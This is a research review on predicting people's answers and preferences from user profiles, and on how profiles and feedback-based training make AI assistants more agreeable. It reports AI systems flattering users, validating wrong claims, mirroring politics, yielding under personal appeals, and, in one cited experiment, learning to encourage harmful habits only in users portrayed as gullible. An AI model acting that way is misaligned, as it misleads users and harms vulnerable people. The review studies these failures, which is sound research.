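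A record of kept and broken promises helped more. When students promised something they had not yet done in that game, the models predicted they would keep their word 69 percent of the time, but the students did so only 40 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a list of what the student had said and done in each earlier round, and the prediction fell to 40 percent. There were only 53 such rounds, so the exact match is partly luck. Still, the list showed directly how reliable the student's promises were, which the models would otherwise have had to infer.

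### Training on other people's answers

A model can also learn from other people's data which answers tend to occur together. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' profiles and their answers to the target questions. When profiles contained interviews and survey answers, this training raised the model's accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, the best result in the study. With only demographics, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2 percent, so the extra accuracy depended on detailed profiles. Decision trees, a much simpler method, reached 72.6 percent from demographics and survey answers, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers.

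Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, applied this idea on a larger scale with Chiron, which they released in November 2026. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, and trained it on three tasks together:

- estimating people's scores on 109 psychological characteristics from their answers or writing
- predicting answers withheld from a person's record, using about 1.07 million answers from 192,179 records
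- reproducing the spread of answers in published social science experiments.

The test of individual prediction had 4,767 cases in 29 domains, from people or records not in the training data. Most domains were questionnaires about personality, attitudes or mental health, and a few were collections of personal writing. Each model was given part of a person's record and predicted the rest. This table shows the average share of predictions that were exactly right.

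| Model | 25 domains in prediction training | 4 domains left out of it | All 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron | 0.522 | 0.391 | 0.504 |
| Best of the other four models | 0.425 | 0.370 | 0.418 |
| Worst of the other four models | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |

Chiron was compared with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Qwen model before training. It came first in 28 of the 29 domains, and its overall accuracy was up to 28.4 percent higher than that of the three frontier models. But its lead over the best of those models was 9.7 points in familiar domains and only 2.1 points in the other four, so much of the gain seems to come from learning how people usually answer particular questionnaires. Chiron may also have seen people's answers to three of these four domains during training, because they are among the questionnaires listed for its first task.

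All the models had the same information about each person, so the comparison measures the benefit of training, not of the profile. The competing models had no examples of how other people answered the target questions. Decision trees did well in Park and colleagues' study, so a simple statistical model trained on the same answers would be harder to beat than an untrained language model.

Chiron also did better than the other models at the kind of trait inference that earlier interview studies found difficult. Its estimates from people's writing had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire scores, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for the other models. A correlation of 0.39 still leaves about 85 percent of the variance in people's scores unexplained.

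### Which inputs help most

The best predictor of a person's answer or choice is usually what they said or did in a similar case. Past decisions were the strongest input in the prisoner's dilemma, and a reader's earlier ratings were the strongest in iNews. Survey answers are similarly useful when they concern related matters.

Kinzinger and Hartmann started their German twins with 38 basic facts about each person and added up to 728 other answers about work, housing, health, family and income, the same areas that the held-out questions covered. The added answers raised accuracy by 5.2 points and the correlation across people by 0.22, averaged over three models and several ways of prompting them. The first quarter of the added answers did not improve accuracy, and most of the gain came from the second and third quarters. Starting with the questions on which people varied most made no detectable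 difference compared with choosing questions at random.

These gains are much larger than those in Peng and colleagues' studies, where the full profile added 0.2 points and 0.05 over demographics alone. The profiles were of similar length, so the most likely explanation is that the ones here related more closely to the questions.

Choosing relevant answers can work better than supplying all of them. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used the purchase questions from Twin-2K-500. Its system searched for parts of the survey that helped to predict what 20 people would buy, and selected seven answers, four about how freely someone spends and three about whether they avoid popular brands. It also wrote a rule for using them, which included counting a dislike of popular brands only when the product is from a popular brand. For 30 new people and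 20 new products, GPT-5.4 nano predicted 57.3 percent of the yes-or-no choices correctly with the full survey transcript and 62.3 percent with the seven answers and the rule. When the same predictions were scored against the answers people gave on a second occasion, 55.8 and 62.6 percent were correct.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from knowing the individual, because the rule was also new and could improve predictions for anyone. Deng and colleagues ran the swapped-profile control only on decision trees, which had learned from the first 20 people's actual choices. A tree that used scores for spending and brand preference was right 68.5 percent of the time with the person's own scores and 65.2 percent with someone else's. The individual information added about 3 percentage points, and most of the tree's accuracy came from the product and its price. People matched their own earlier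 choices 85 percent of the time, so much of what drives these purchases is still missing from the predictions. The same approach had no detectable benefit on questions about cognitive biases.

Narratives are most useful when they add facts that a questionnaire didn't ask about. Summarising answers that researchers already have is less promising. When the profile was complete, all three models in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study predicted more accurately from raw answers than from a written summary. In Twin-2K-500, replacing the answers with a summary lowered accuracy from 71.7 to 68.0 percent. Peng and colleagues tested a summary about a tenth as long as the full profile, which gave each person's scores with percentile ranks. It performed about as well as the raw answers, but the raw answers had added little.

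Demographics are easy to collect, and they accounted for most of the small gain in accuracy over an empty profile in Peng and colleagues' studies. But they predict an individual's opinions poorly, as the General Social Survey results show.

The evidence for trait scores is the weakest. More than half of the questions in the Twin-2K-500 profiles came from personality questionnaires, yet the full profiles barely improved on demographics. In the prisoner's dilemma, real Big Five scores corrected only part of one small bias. Trait scores may be more useful for predicting related questionnaire answers, but that is a narrower task than predicting what someone will choose. A developer who can ask a user only a few questions should ask about past decisions similar to the one being predicted.

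## Whether a profile predicts which replies a person prefers

A survey question usually covers one thing, but someone choosing between two chatbot replies judges their tone, length, content and agreement with their own views together. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, point out that the choice alone doesn't show whether content or presentation decided it. One person may pick a reply because it explains inflation correctly and another may pick the same reply because it has shorter paragraphs, but the data record the same choice for both.

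What people say they value is also a weak guide to which replies they prefer. In PRISM, the dataset later used to test P-DPO, participants first rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them. They then talked with 21 models, rated the replies, and explained what had mattered in choosing their favourite. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) found only weak correlations between the survey answers and these explanations. Some of the difference may come from the replies people had to choose from, since someone who values factuality can't use it to choose between four accurate replies.

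Ryan and colleagues tested whether models could predict individual choices in PRISM. They kept only pairs of replies on which five AI judges disagreed strongly, so the task was deliberately hard. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Information about the person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 54.4% |
| Demographics | 53.9% |
| Notes from earlier conversations | 54.2% |
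| Written persona inferred from earlier choices | 53.8% |
| Selected earlier choices | 57.8% |

Only the earlier choices clearly helped, and two smaller Llama models gained less from them or nothing. Prediction is difficult partly because people don't always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply 74 percent of the time if they had originally called it much better, and 59 percent if slightly better.

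### What people preferred in PRISM-X

In September 2025, almost two years after PRISM, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, for an experiment called PRISM-X. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B
- the same model fine-tuned with ordinary DPO on all participants' PRISM ratings
- the same model fine-tuned with P-DPO, which also learns a representation of each person
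- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt.

Participants wrote an opening message and chose the best of four models' replies. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said what they would hypothetically pay for each. They did this four times, once for each type of conversation: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject, and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had not included conversations about emotional wellbeing.

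| Measure | Individual fine-tuning | Pooled fine-tuning | Generic model | Profile in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply chosen as best | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of that choice, relative to generic | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Odds of ranking first after conversation, relative to generic | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to generic | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

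Both fine-tuned models beat the generic one, even in conversations about wellbeing. But fitting the model to the individual raised its rating by only 1.5 points over pooled training, about a quarter of the total gain. The rankings after conversation showed no detectable difference between the individual and pooled models. When people chose a first reply from one of these two models, it came from the individual version 53 percent of the time. The earlier P-DPO test with simulated users had suggested a larger advantage.

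Even the 1.5 points may not come entirely from information about the person, because P-DPO also changes how the model is trained. PRISM-X did not test a version that used another participant's learned representation, which would have separated the two explanations.

The small difference is surprising, because when people disagree about the same replies, pooled training favours the majority's preference. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences overlap more than this argument implies, and that a pooled model can learn which style suits which question. If people asking about religion want more careful replies than people asking for recipes, the model can adapt without knowing who is asking. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation, because 92 percent of participants agreed that their 2023 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour still reflected what they wanted.

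The prompted model did worse than the generic one, partly because of what the prompts contained. Its average rating was 52 when the prompt gave only the person's demographics. The rating rose to 59, about the same as the generic model's, when the prompt also included a summary of the person's earlier conversations and ratings. Kirk and colleagues used small open models for this condition and did not optimise the prompts, so stronger models might do better.

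### Length and flattery

The fine-tuned models wrote longer replies. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. As a rough calculation, length alone would therefore give these odds relative to the generic model:

fine-tuned models: 1.57^0.49 ≈ 1.25

prompted model: 1.57^−0.44 ≈ 0.82

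These figures account for most of pooled fine-tuning's advantage (1.31) and nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage (0.80), but less of individual fine-tuning's advantage (1.46). Kirk and colleagues' own adjustment for length gave a similar result. The individually fine-tuned model still beat the generic model on every main measure, while the pooled model lost much more of its lead.

The models in PRISM had instructions to keep replies within 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings. Training on those ratings still produced longer replies.

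GPT-5.4 also scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits, including relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Change in user's rating per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No detectable effect |

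The last column controls for length and the other three traits. Multiplying the two columns suggests that fine-tuning raised ratings by about 2.2 points through specificity, 1.1 through sycophancy and 0.7 through relationship-seeking. These correlations don't prove that flattery caused the higher ratings, but they fit a plausible cycle in which people rate flattering replies higher and training then makes such replies more common.

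The table shows increases for both fine-tuned models relative to the other two. These increases are evidence about training on people's immediate preferences, and don't show that fitting a model to one person makes it more sycophantic.

### How simulated users compared with real ones

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the person's real conversations, and in another it did so after holding its own. The table below compares the results with people's self-consistency, which is how well their ratings of the four models matched their rankings in the same session. The last column is calculated from the published rank correlations.

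| Source of the ranking | Favourite model correct | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The odds from the main experiment imply that about a third of people ranked the individually fine-tuned model first. Always guessing that model would therefore identify people's favourites about as often as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. The simulation using those conversations still reproduced the overall order of the four models.

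GPT-4o also had a strong bias towards whichever model came first in its prompt. After conversations in which it simulated the user, it ranked the first model best 45 percent of the time and the last model best 7 percent of the time. Real people ranked the model in each position best between 23 and 29 percent of the time. GPT-4o was also far more sycophantic as a user, scoring 3.4 out of 10 against 1.2 for people. In real conversations, when either the person or the model was sycophantic, the other tended to become more so, whereas models became less sycophantic after a simulated user flattered them. A developer who tests only with simulated users could miss how sycophancy escalates in real conversations.

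More advanced simulators may do better, but artificial preferences remain common in this research. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, tests methods for predicting individual preferences on three benchmarks. In two, the users are constructed from different priorities about reply quality. In the third, they are simulated by combining existing reward models, which score replies.

### Newer models with a user's own memories

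*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested prompting with much stronger models and real users. It used 87 people's own ChatGPT queries and profiles built from their past chats and recent experiences. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote two replies to each query, one with nine retrieved memories and one without. The instructions for using the memories varied.

| Instruction | Preferred reply with memories | Preferred reply without | No preference |
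|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Results also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude's replies with memories by 48 to 37 percent and GPT-5.2's by 44 to 35, but preferred Gemini's replies without them by 60 to 31. The study selected queries where the memories changed the reply substantially, so the differences would probably be smaller across all the queries people make.

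AI judges were unreliable at deciding when to personalise. Given the query, the memories and both replies, a language model predicted people's strong preferences correctly 59.6 percent of the time, and it favoured the personalised replies more than people did. A simple regression reached 72.8 percent using about a dozen features of the replies, including whether the memories were relevant and whether the reply made unwarranted assumptions about the person. The regression was fitted to other participants' data and weighted the features the same way for everyone, so it captured how people in general like an assistant to use personal information.

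### Selecting preferences by personality

Most people's histories contain many preferences that have nothing to do with the current request. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the Big Five personality traits to find the useful ones. A person who avoids parties and dislikes small talk might want a quiet weekend activity, even if they have never mentioned weekends.

To test this, they generated 1,200 preferences with matching multiple-choice questions, each built around a high or low score on one trait. In one example, someone enjoys concerts only from the standing area near the stage, and the question is how to get tickets for a festival. The correct answer is a front-stage pass, and the wrong ones include a grandstand seat and a quiet VIP lounge. Models saw five preferences from other situations, but not the preference behind the question. The five either came from a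 mixture of traits or all matched the trait behind the question.

| Model | No preferences | Mixed traits | Matching trait | Matching trait, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.75% | 29.25% | 63.00% | 76.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.75% | 29.50% | 88.75% | 89.00% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.50% | 63.50% | 97.50% | 99.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.00% | 61.50% | 99.25% | 99.25% |

Gemma's accuracy rose from 29.25 to 76 percent through two changes. Selecting preferences that matched the trait raised it to 63 percent, and telling the model which trait each preference expressed added the other 13 points. Both changes relied on the dataset's trait labels. When Gemma had to infer the traits from the preference statements, it was right 54.5 percent of the time and did especially badly with low scores.

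The comparison shows that models can recognise a pattern across different topics and apply it to a new one. It is much weaker evidence that personality determines what real people prefer, because Zhao and colleagues built that connection into the questions. They wanted the correct answer to express the same trait as the hidden preference and the wrong answers not to. Gemini scored 97.75 percent when it saw only trait labels for the preferences and answers, without the text of the preferences, so it could answer almost every question by matching labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also generated the dataset.

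Two other results better indicate the practical benefit. On PrefEval, an existing synthetic dataset not built around personality, matching preferences raised accuracy from 67.5 to 82.5 percent, less than half of Gemma's gain on the new dataset. When a search system had to find useful preferences without trait labels, Gemma scored 30.25 percent with ordinary search and 43 percent after the system learned to group preferences by trait.

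Zhao and colleagues also gave 15 people questions that matched each person's strongest traits, and the participants approved of the intended answer 91 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but it would show that personality made the difference only if people with the opposite traits rejected the same answers.

### When a profile does not imply a preference

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a user's profile and the preference being predicted concern different things. For example, the user's past chats might describe how they handle deadlines and colleagues, while the new request is for help after a distressing event. Searching the chats will not find a statement of what kind of emotional support they want.

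The benchmark has 3,504 invented users, including 128 for testing. A model has to infer a user's most prominent trait from the chats, then give advice based on an emotion-regulation strategy that suits that trait, such as reappraisal (thinking about an event differently). The table shows how often each method's advice used the intended strategy, averaged over six models.

| What the model received | Correct strategy |
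|---|---|
| No history | 21.5% |
| Full chat history | 18.4% |
| Chats most similar in meaning to the request | 22.7% |
| Summary of the chats | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning on other users' histories and replies | 18.0% |

The summary's advantage is only three or four answers out of 128. Models trained specifically to identify the trait were right over 96 percent of the time, so the history did contain clues to it. The models lacked the link from trait to strategy, and training on examples that spelled it out raised accuracy by 44 points. When the history instead contained a direct statement such as "I prefer to regulate my emotions via reappraisal", fine-tuned models were always right.

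A model that scores low on this test may still serve users well. Jiang and colleagues took the links between traits and strategies from psychological research, where they are tendencies across many people, and used them as the correct answers for individuals. A real person with the same trait might want different advice. Jiang and colleagues accept this limitation and say such links should never override what a user has asked for. People may also habitually use a strategy that they would not want an assistant to recommend.

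In a second task, models had to judge whether a user's leisure interests matched the type usually associated with their job. Fine-tuned models were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the history. Models can therefore learn some indirect connections, but this task tests knowledge of occupations more than knowledge of anyone's preferences.

### Health messages written with Big Five scores

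*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer messages written with their personality in mind. Ninety people recalled five moments from the past week and gave details such as their activity, mood, stress and location. Eight versions of GPT-4o then decided whether to send an encouraging message about physical activity, and wrote one if so. The eight versions came from four methods of generating messages, each used with and without the person's Big Five scores. Participants rated the 2,345 resulting messages on qualities such as relevance, professionalism and how the message made them feel.

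Adding the trait scores had no detectable effect on people's ratings of individual messages, for any outcome. All the messages could already draw on details of the person's current situation, so this tested whether trait scores add anything to a good description of that situation.

However, people who received a larger share of personality-informed messages gave better ratings overall on 14 of 17 outcomes. Hofer and colleagues suggest that a consistent style may gradually build rapport. The evidence is weak because the shares ranged only from 40 to 57 percent and depended on which messages the models sent, not on random assignment. Each person also rated everything in one session, which left little time for rapport to develop. Differences between people accounted for more than half of the variation in most ratings, so a few generous raters who got more of these messages could have affected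 the result. The comparison between messages rated by the same person is more reliable, and it showed no benefit.

### Pooled training, prompting or individual training

For a developer who can retrain the model, pooled training is a better starting point than individual training. It produced about three-quarters of the rating gain in PRISM-X, works for new users, and requires no personal data once the model is in use. Individual training makes more sense if users have already rated many replies and clearly disagree about how the model should answer the same request. The developer can then test each user's learned representation against the pooled model and against another user's representation. If another user's works just as well, there is no reason to store one for each person.

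Many developers can't retrain the model they use, so prompting is their main option. They should ask users for direct preferences, such as short answers or no unsolicited advice, instead of inferring them from trait scores. The model should use personal information only where it would improve the reply, and developers should test whether real users prefer its replies to those the same model gives without a profile. People in PRISM-X also found it more acceptable for a model to use what users had told it directly. They rated methods based on explicit feedback or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from information such as chat history or psychological characteristics.

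People in PRISM-X gave higher ratings to more sycophantic replies, so a method may win a preference test partly by flattering its users. Developers therefore can't safely choose between these methods on ratings alone and need to measure sycophancy separately.

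## How a user profile makes an assistant more agreeable

### From a forecast to flattery

An assistant may well be right when it predicts that a user will dislike being corrected. The prediction itself isn't sycophantic, but using it to choose what to say can lead to sycophancy, because the reply a user would rate highest is sometimes wrong.

Suppose Maya and Tom each ask an assistant whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine. In both stories the ending contradicts the opening, so the correct answer is no. The assistant has drafted two replies, one that explains the problem and one that says the story is wonderful. A predictor estimates each user's rating out of 10. It starts at 5, adds 2 if the reply is correct, and adds w if the reply is flattering, where w is how much the user values validation. Maya's w is 1 and Tom's is 4.

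| Reply | Maya's predicted rating | Tom's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and unwelcome | 7 | 7 |
| Flattering and wrong | 6 | 9 |

If the assistant sends the reply with the higher predicted rating, Maya hears about the flaw and Tom doesn't. A more accurate predictor wouldn't fix this, because the predictions may already be correct.

Tact alone doesn't solve the problem either. An honest reply in kinder words might get 40 percent of the flattery bonus, which would bring Tom's rating to 8.6. That would be a good use of his profile, but the flattering reply would still score higher, at 9. Tom's rating also reflects how he feels when he reads the reply, and he may feel differently when the magazine rejects the story.

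Profiles can increase or decrease the total amount of flattery, depending on the mix of users. Without profiles, the assistant has to use the average w for everyone. If four in five users are like Maya, the average is 1.6, the flattering reply scores 6.6, and everyone gets the correct reply. Adding profiles would then give users like Tom the flattering reply instead. If three in five users are like Tom, the average is 2.8, the flattering reply scores 7.8, and everyone gets flattery. In that case, users like Maya would get the correct reply only once profiles were added.

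### Training on users' reactions

Training can build in the same preference, so an assistant doesn't need to compare drafts for every message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emojis that people can attach to its chatbot's replies. Meta trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

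Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot to raise the predicted chance of a heart, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than a version trained without that reward. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the gain was roughly three hearts per 10,000 replies. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward them. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and their predictor used no information about the user beyond the conversation.

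In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave the model information about each user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes how they trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. The model learned to encourage the habit in the first group and give the others appropriate advice, even when the first group made up only 2 percent of users.

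This is similar to the story example but with higher stakes, and it shows that a model can learn to treat users differently without anyone programming it to. The users were simulated and their preferences were extreme, so the experiment can't show how common such behaviour is. But it does show that averages can be misleading. If harmful replies rose from 0 to 100 percent for 2 percent of users and stayed the same for everyone else, the average across all users would rise by only 2 percentage points.

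Developers more often train models on people's choices between two replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the preferred reply was also the more agreeable one in three datasets of such choices. The datasets were HH-RLHF, with choices by paid workers; Chatbot Arena, with votes by visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, with choices by people in five countries.

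| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Human raters reward validation only weakly on average, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. An exception that matters for personal advice is Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral questions or their dealings with other people. For the same kind of claim, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters, who are visitors to a public website, seem to like being told they were in the right, whereas Community Alignment's raters, who were recruited to express a range of values, did not reward it.

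Developers also use language models as judges in training, and the judges' instructions can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement and trained a small Llama model on each. The models agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time when the instructions emphasised the value and 36.9 percent when they emphasised its opposite. Among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

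### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

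OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and adjustments to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on the usual automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

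OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but said "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". The update changed both the training and the use of memory, so we can't tell from this episode how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of a profile, researchers have to ask the same model the same question with and without one.

### Memory profiles from real conversations

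Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, made this comparison with real users. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini in place of their usual one. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on subjects from statistics to cooking. The researchers then used a model to turn each person's conversations into a memory profile of up to 20 sentences, focused on personality.

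The study tested five models on ten personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person asking to be at fault in all ten. One person, who had a visa, went to sleep in a free hotel and left a friend without a visa at the airport for 17 hours. Another had refused to watch *The Sound of Music* with a friend's family at Christmas. Each model replied in no more than 75 words, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Replies that did not were counted as sycophantic agreement.

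The table shows how often this happened without any context and how many percentage points three kinds of context added. The unrelated chats were artificial conversations with no information about the user. An asterisk marks a change that the main analysis could not distinguish from chance.

| Model | No context | Unrelated chats | User's own chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
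| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |

The memory profile raised Gemini's rate of agreement from 30 to about 75 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini's rate rose by far fewer points, but it already agreed 73 percent of the time without the profile and could rise by only 27 points. The two increases were similar as a share of the maximum possible, at about 60 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 64 percent for Gemini.

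The changes for the user's own chats and memory profiles are estimates for participants who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression handled the other groups separately. Weighting all the groups by size gives a similar 42 points for Gemini's memory profiles, but about 6 points for GPT-5.1 instead of 3. In a second regression, which analysed all the kinds of context together, GPT-5.1's increase was 5.8 points and statistically significant. GPT-5.1 may therefore have been affected, though clearly less than the first three models.

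Knowing more about the user does not seem to explain why the models became more agreeable. The users' own chats contained everything in the memory profiles and more, yet had much smaller effects on Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini. Participants also rated how accurately Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini had inferred their personalities, and more accurate inferences did not lead to more agreement.

The prompt may explain the difference. Jain and colleagues told the model to use the user's personality traits to formulate its answer when they supplied a memory profile, but not when they supplied raw chats. They acknowledge that instructions to personalise may matter more than the information itself. They did not test the same instruction with an empty profile or another user's profile, so the 45 points measure the combined effect of the profile and the instruction.

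The test also counts some reasonable replies as sycophantic. The researchers had ChatGPT shorten each Reddit post to at most 100 words, change partners to friends and leave out the poster's age and gender. Forum readers had judged the full posts, and the shortened versions may lack some of the details that led them to blame the poster. In one shortened version, the poster asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet time after work, and a sensible adviser could say no. This problem affects the sycophancy rates measured without context more than the changes in those rates when context is added, because the dispute was the same in every condition and a student's personality has little bearing on who was at fault.

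### Mirroring political views

An assistant can also present information from the user's point of view without praising or agreeing with them. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, immigration and taxes. The models answered with and without each participant's chats, and participants rated from 1 to 4 how similar each answer was to their own political views.

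The chats made no detectable difference on average, but how well the model had worked out the person's politics did matter. Participants rated each model's description of their views, which it had inferred from their chats, and 71 percent found GPT-4.1 Mini's at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45 percent for Claude's. Claude's policy answers were about 0.4 points closer to the participant's views when its description was very accurate than when it had declined to guess. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the difference was about 0.25 points.

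Some of this pattern could come from people who rate everything highly, because the same participants rated both the descriptions and the answers. But participants' ratings also tended to rise more with context when the model described them better, which generous rating alone would not explain.

Political mirroring therefore seems to depend on information about the user in a way that agreement about personal disputes did not. It is less clear whether this mirroring is sycophantic. The model was asked for only one policy, and choosing one that suits the user isn't an error. It becomes a problem if the user always hears about policies they already support and takes them for a neutral selection.

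### Profiles with Big Five traits

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, used profiles closer to the psychometric profiles in earlier experiments. They created 500 imaginary people by choosing random demographics, two measures of intelligence, and a high or low level of each Big Five trait. GPT-4o turned each combination into a description of 100 to 150 words. Nine models then answered questions with and without one of these descriptions, and were not told how to use it.

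The researchers wanted to separate an assistant's manner from its judgement. GPT-4o mini compared each pair of replies and picked, for instance, the more emotionally validating one. If the profile made no difference, GPT-4o mini would pick the personalised reply 50 percent of the time.

| Quality of the reply | Open-ended advice | Personal disputes |
|---|---|---|
| More emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
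| More suggestive, less directive | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepts the user's framing more | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Places more responsibility on the user | Not tested | 50.3% |

Profiles made most of the models more validating and less direct. The personal disputes came from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, and readers had again judged the posters to be at fault. But here the profile didn't change how much any of the nine models blamed the user.

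When giving open-ended advice, eight of the nine models challenged the user's framing more if they had a profile. Kelley and Riedl see this as a sign of independence. A profile lets a model suggest that the user's real difficulty is anxiety or impatience, which it could not infer from a bare question such as how to avoid buyer's remorse. But the profiles were random and unrelated to the questions. A reply that redirects a practical question towards the user's personality challenges the framing, but may be worse advice.

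These percentages show how often the judge chose one reply over the other, not how much the replies differed. The judge had to choose even when the two were nearly identical, so 65.8 percent could reflect many very small differences.

### Giving way in a debate

Kelley and Riedl also had each model defend a position on a controversial question and then respond to a user who strongly disagreed. The personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 72.6 percent of comparisons on average, with a detectable increase for eight of the nine models. A paragraph about Washington, D.C., rather than the user had no effect. In the one model used to compare them, descriptions containing only age, sex, education and income had almost the same effect as full descriptions that also included the Big Five traits (83.5 and 84.5 percent).

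In this test, a more "open" reply was one that used more tentative language, asked more questions and acknowledged more of the other side. A model can do all of that without changing its position. Personalised replies were more open in 68.1 percent of comparisons even when users said they strongly agreed with the model, so much of the effect seems to come from replies becoming less confident in general rather than conceding to the user's argument.

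Kelley and Riedl tested whether models abandon their positions by having two copies of Qwen3 235B argue for ten rounds. The defender switched sides more often when it had a profile of its opponent and the opponent also argued from personal experience, describing how the issue had affected its family or work. The odds of a switch were then about 2.4 times as high as in an ordinary debate. Giving the defender the profile alone did not make it switch more often.

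The same pattern appeared when a user wanted advice that would undermine a long-term goal, such as reasons to buy something when they were trying to stick to a budget. The profile alone had no detectable effect, but when the user made personal appeals in the conversation, the odds that the assistant would give in were about 4.6 times as high.

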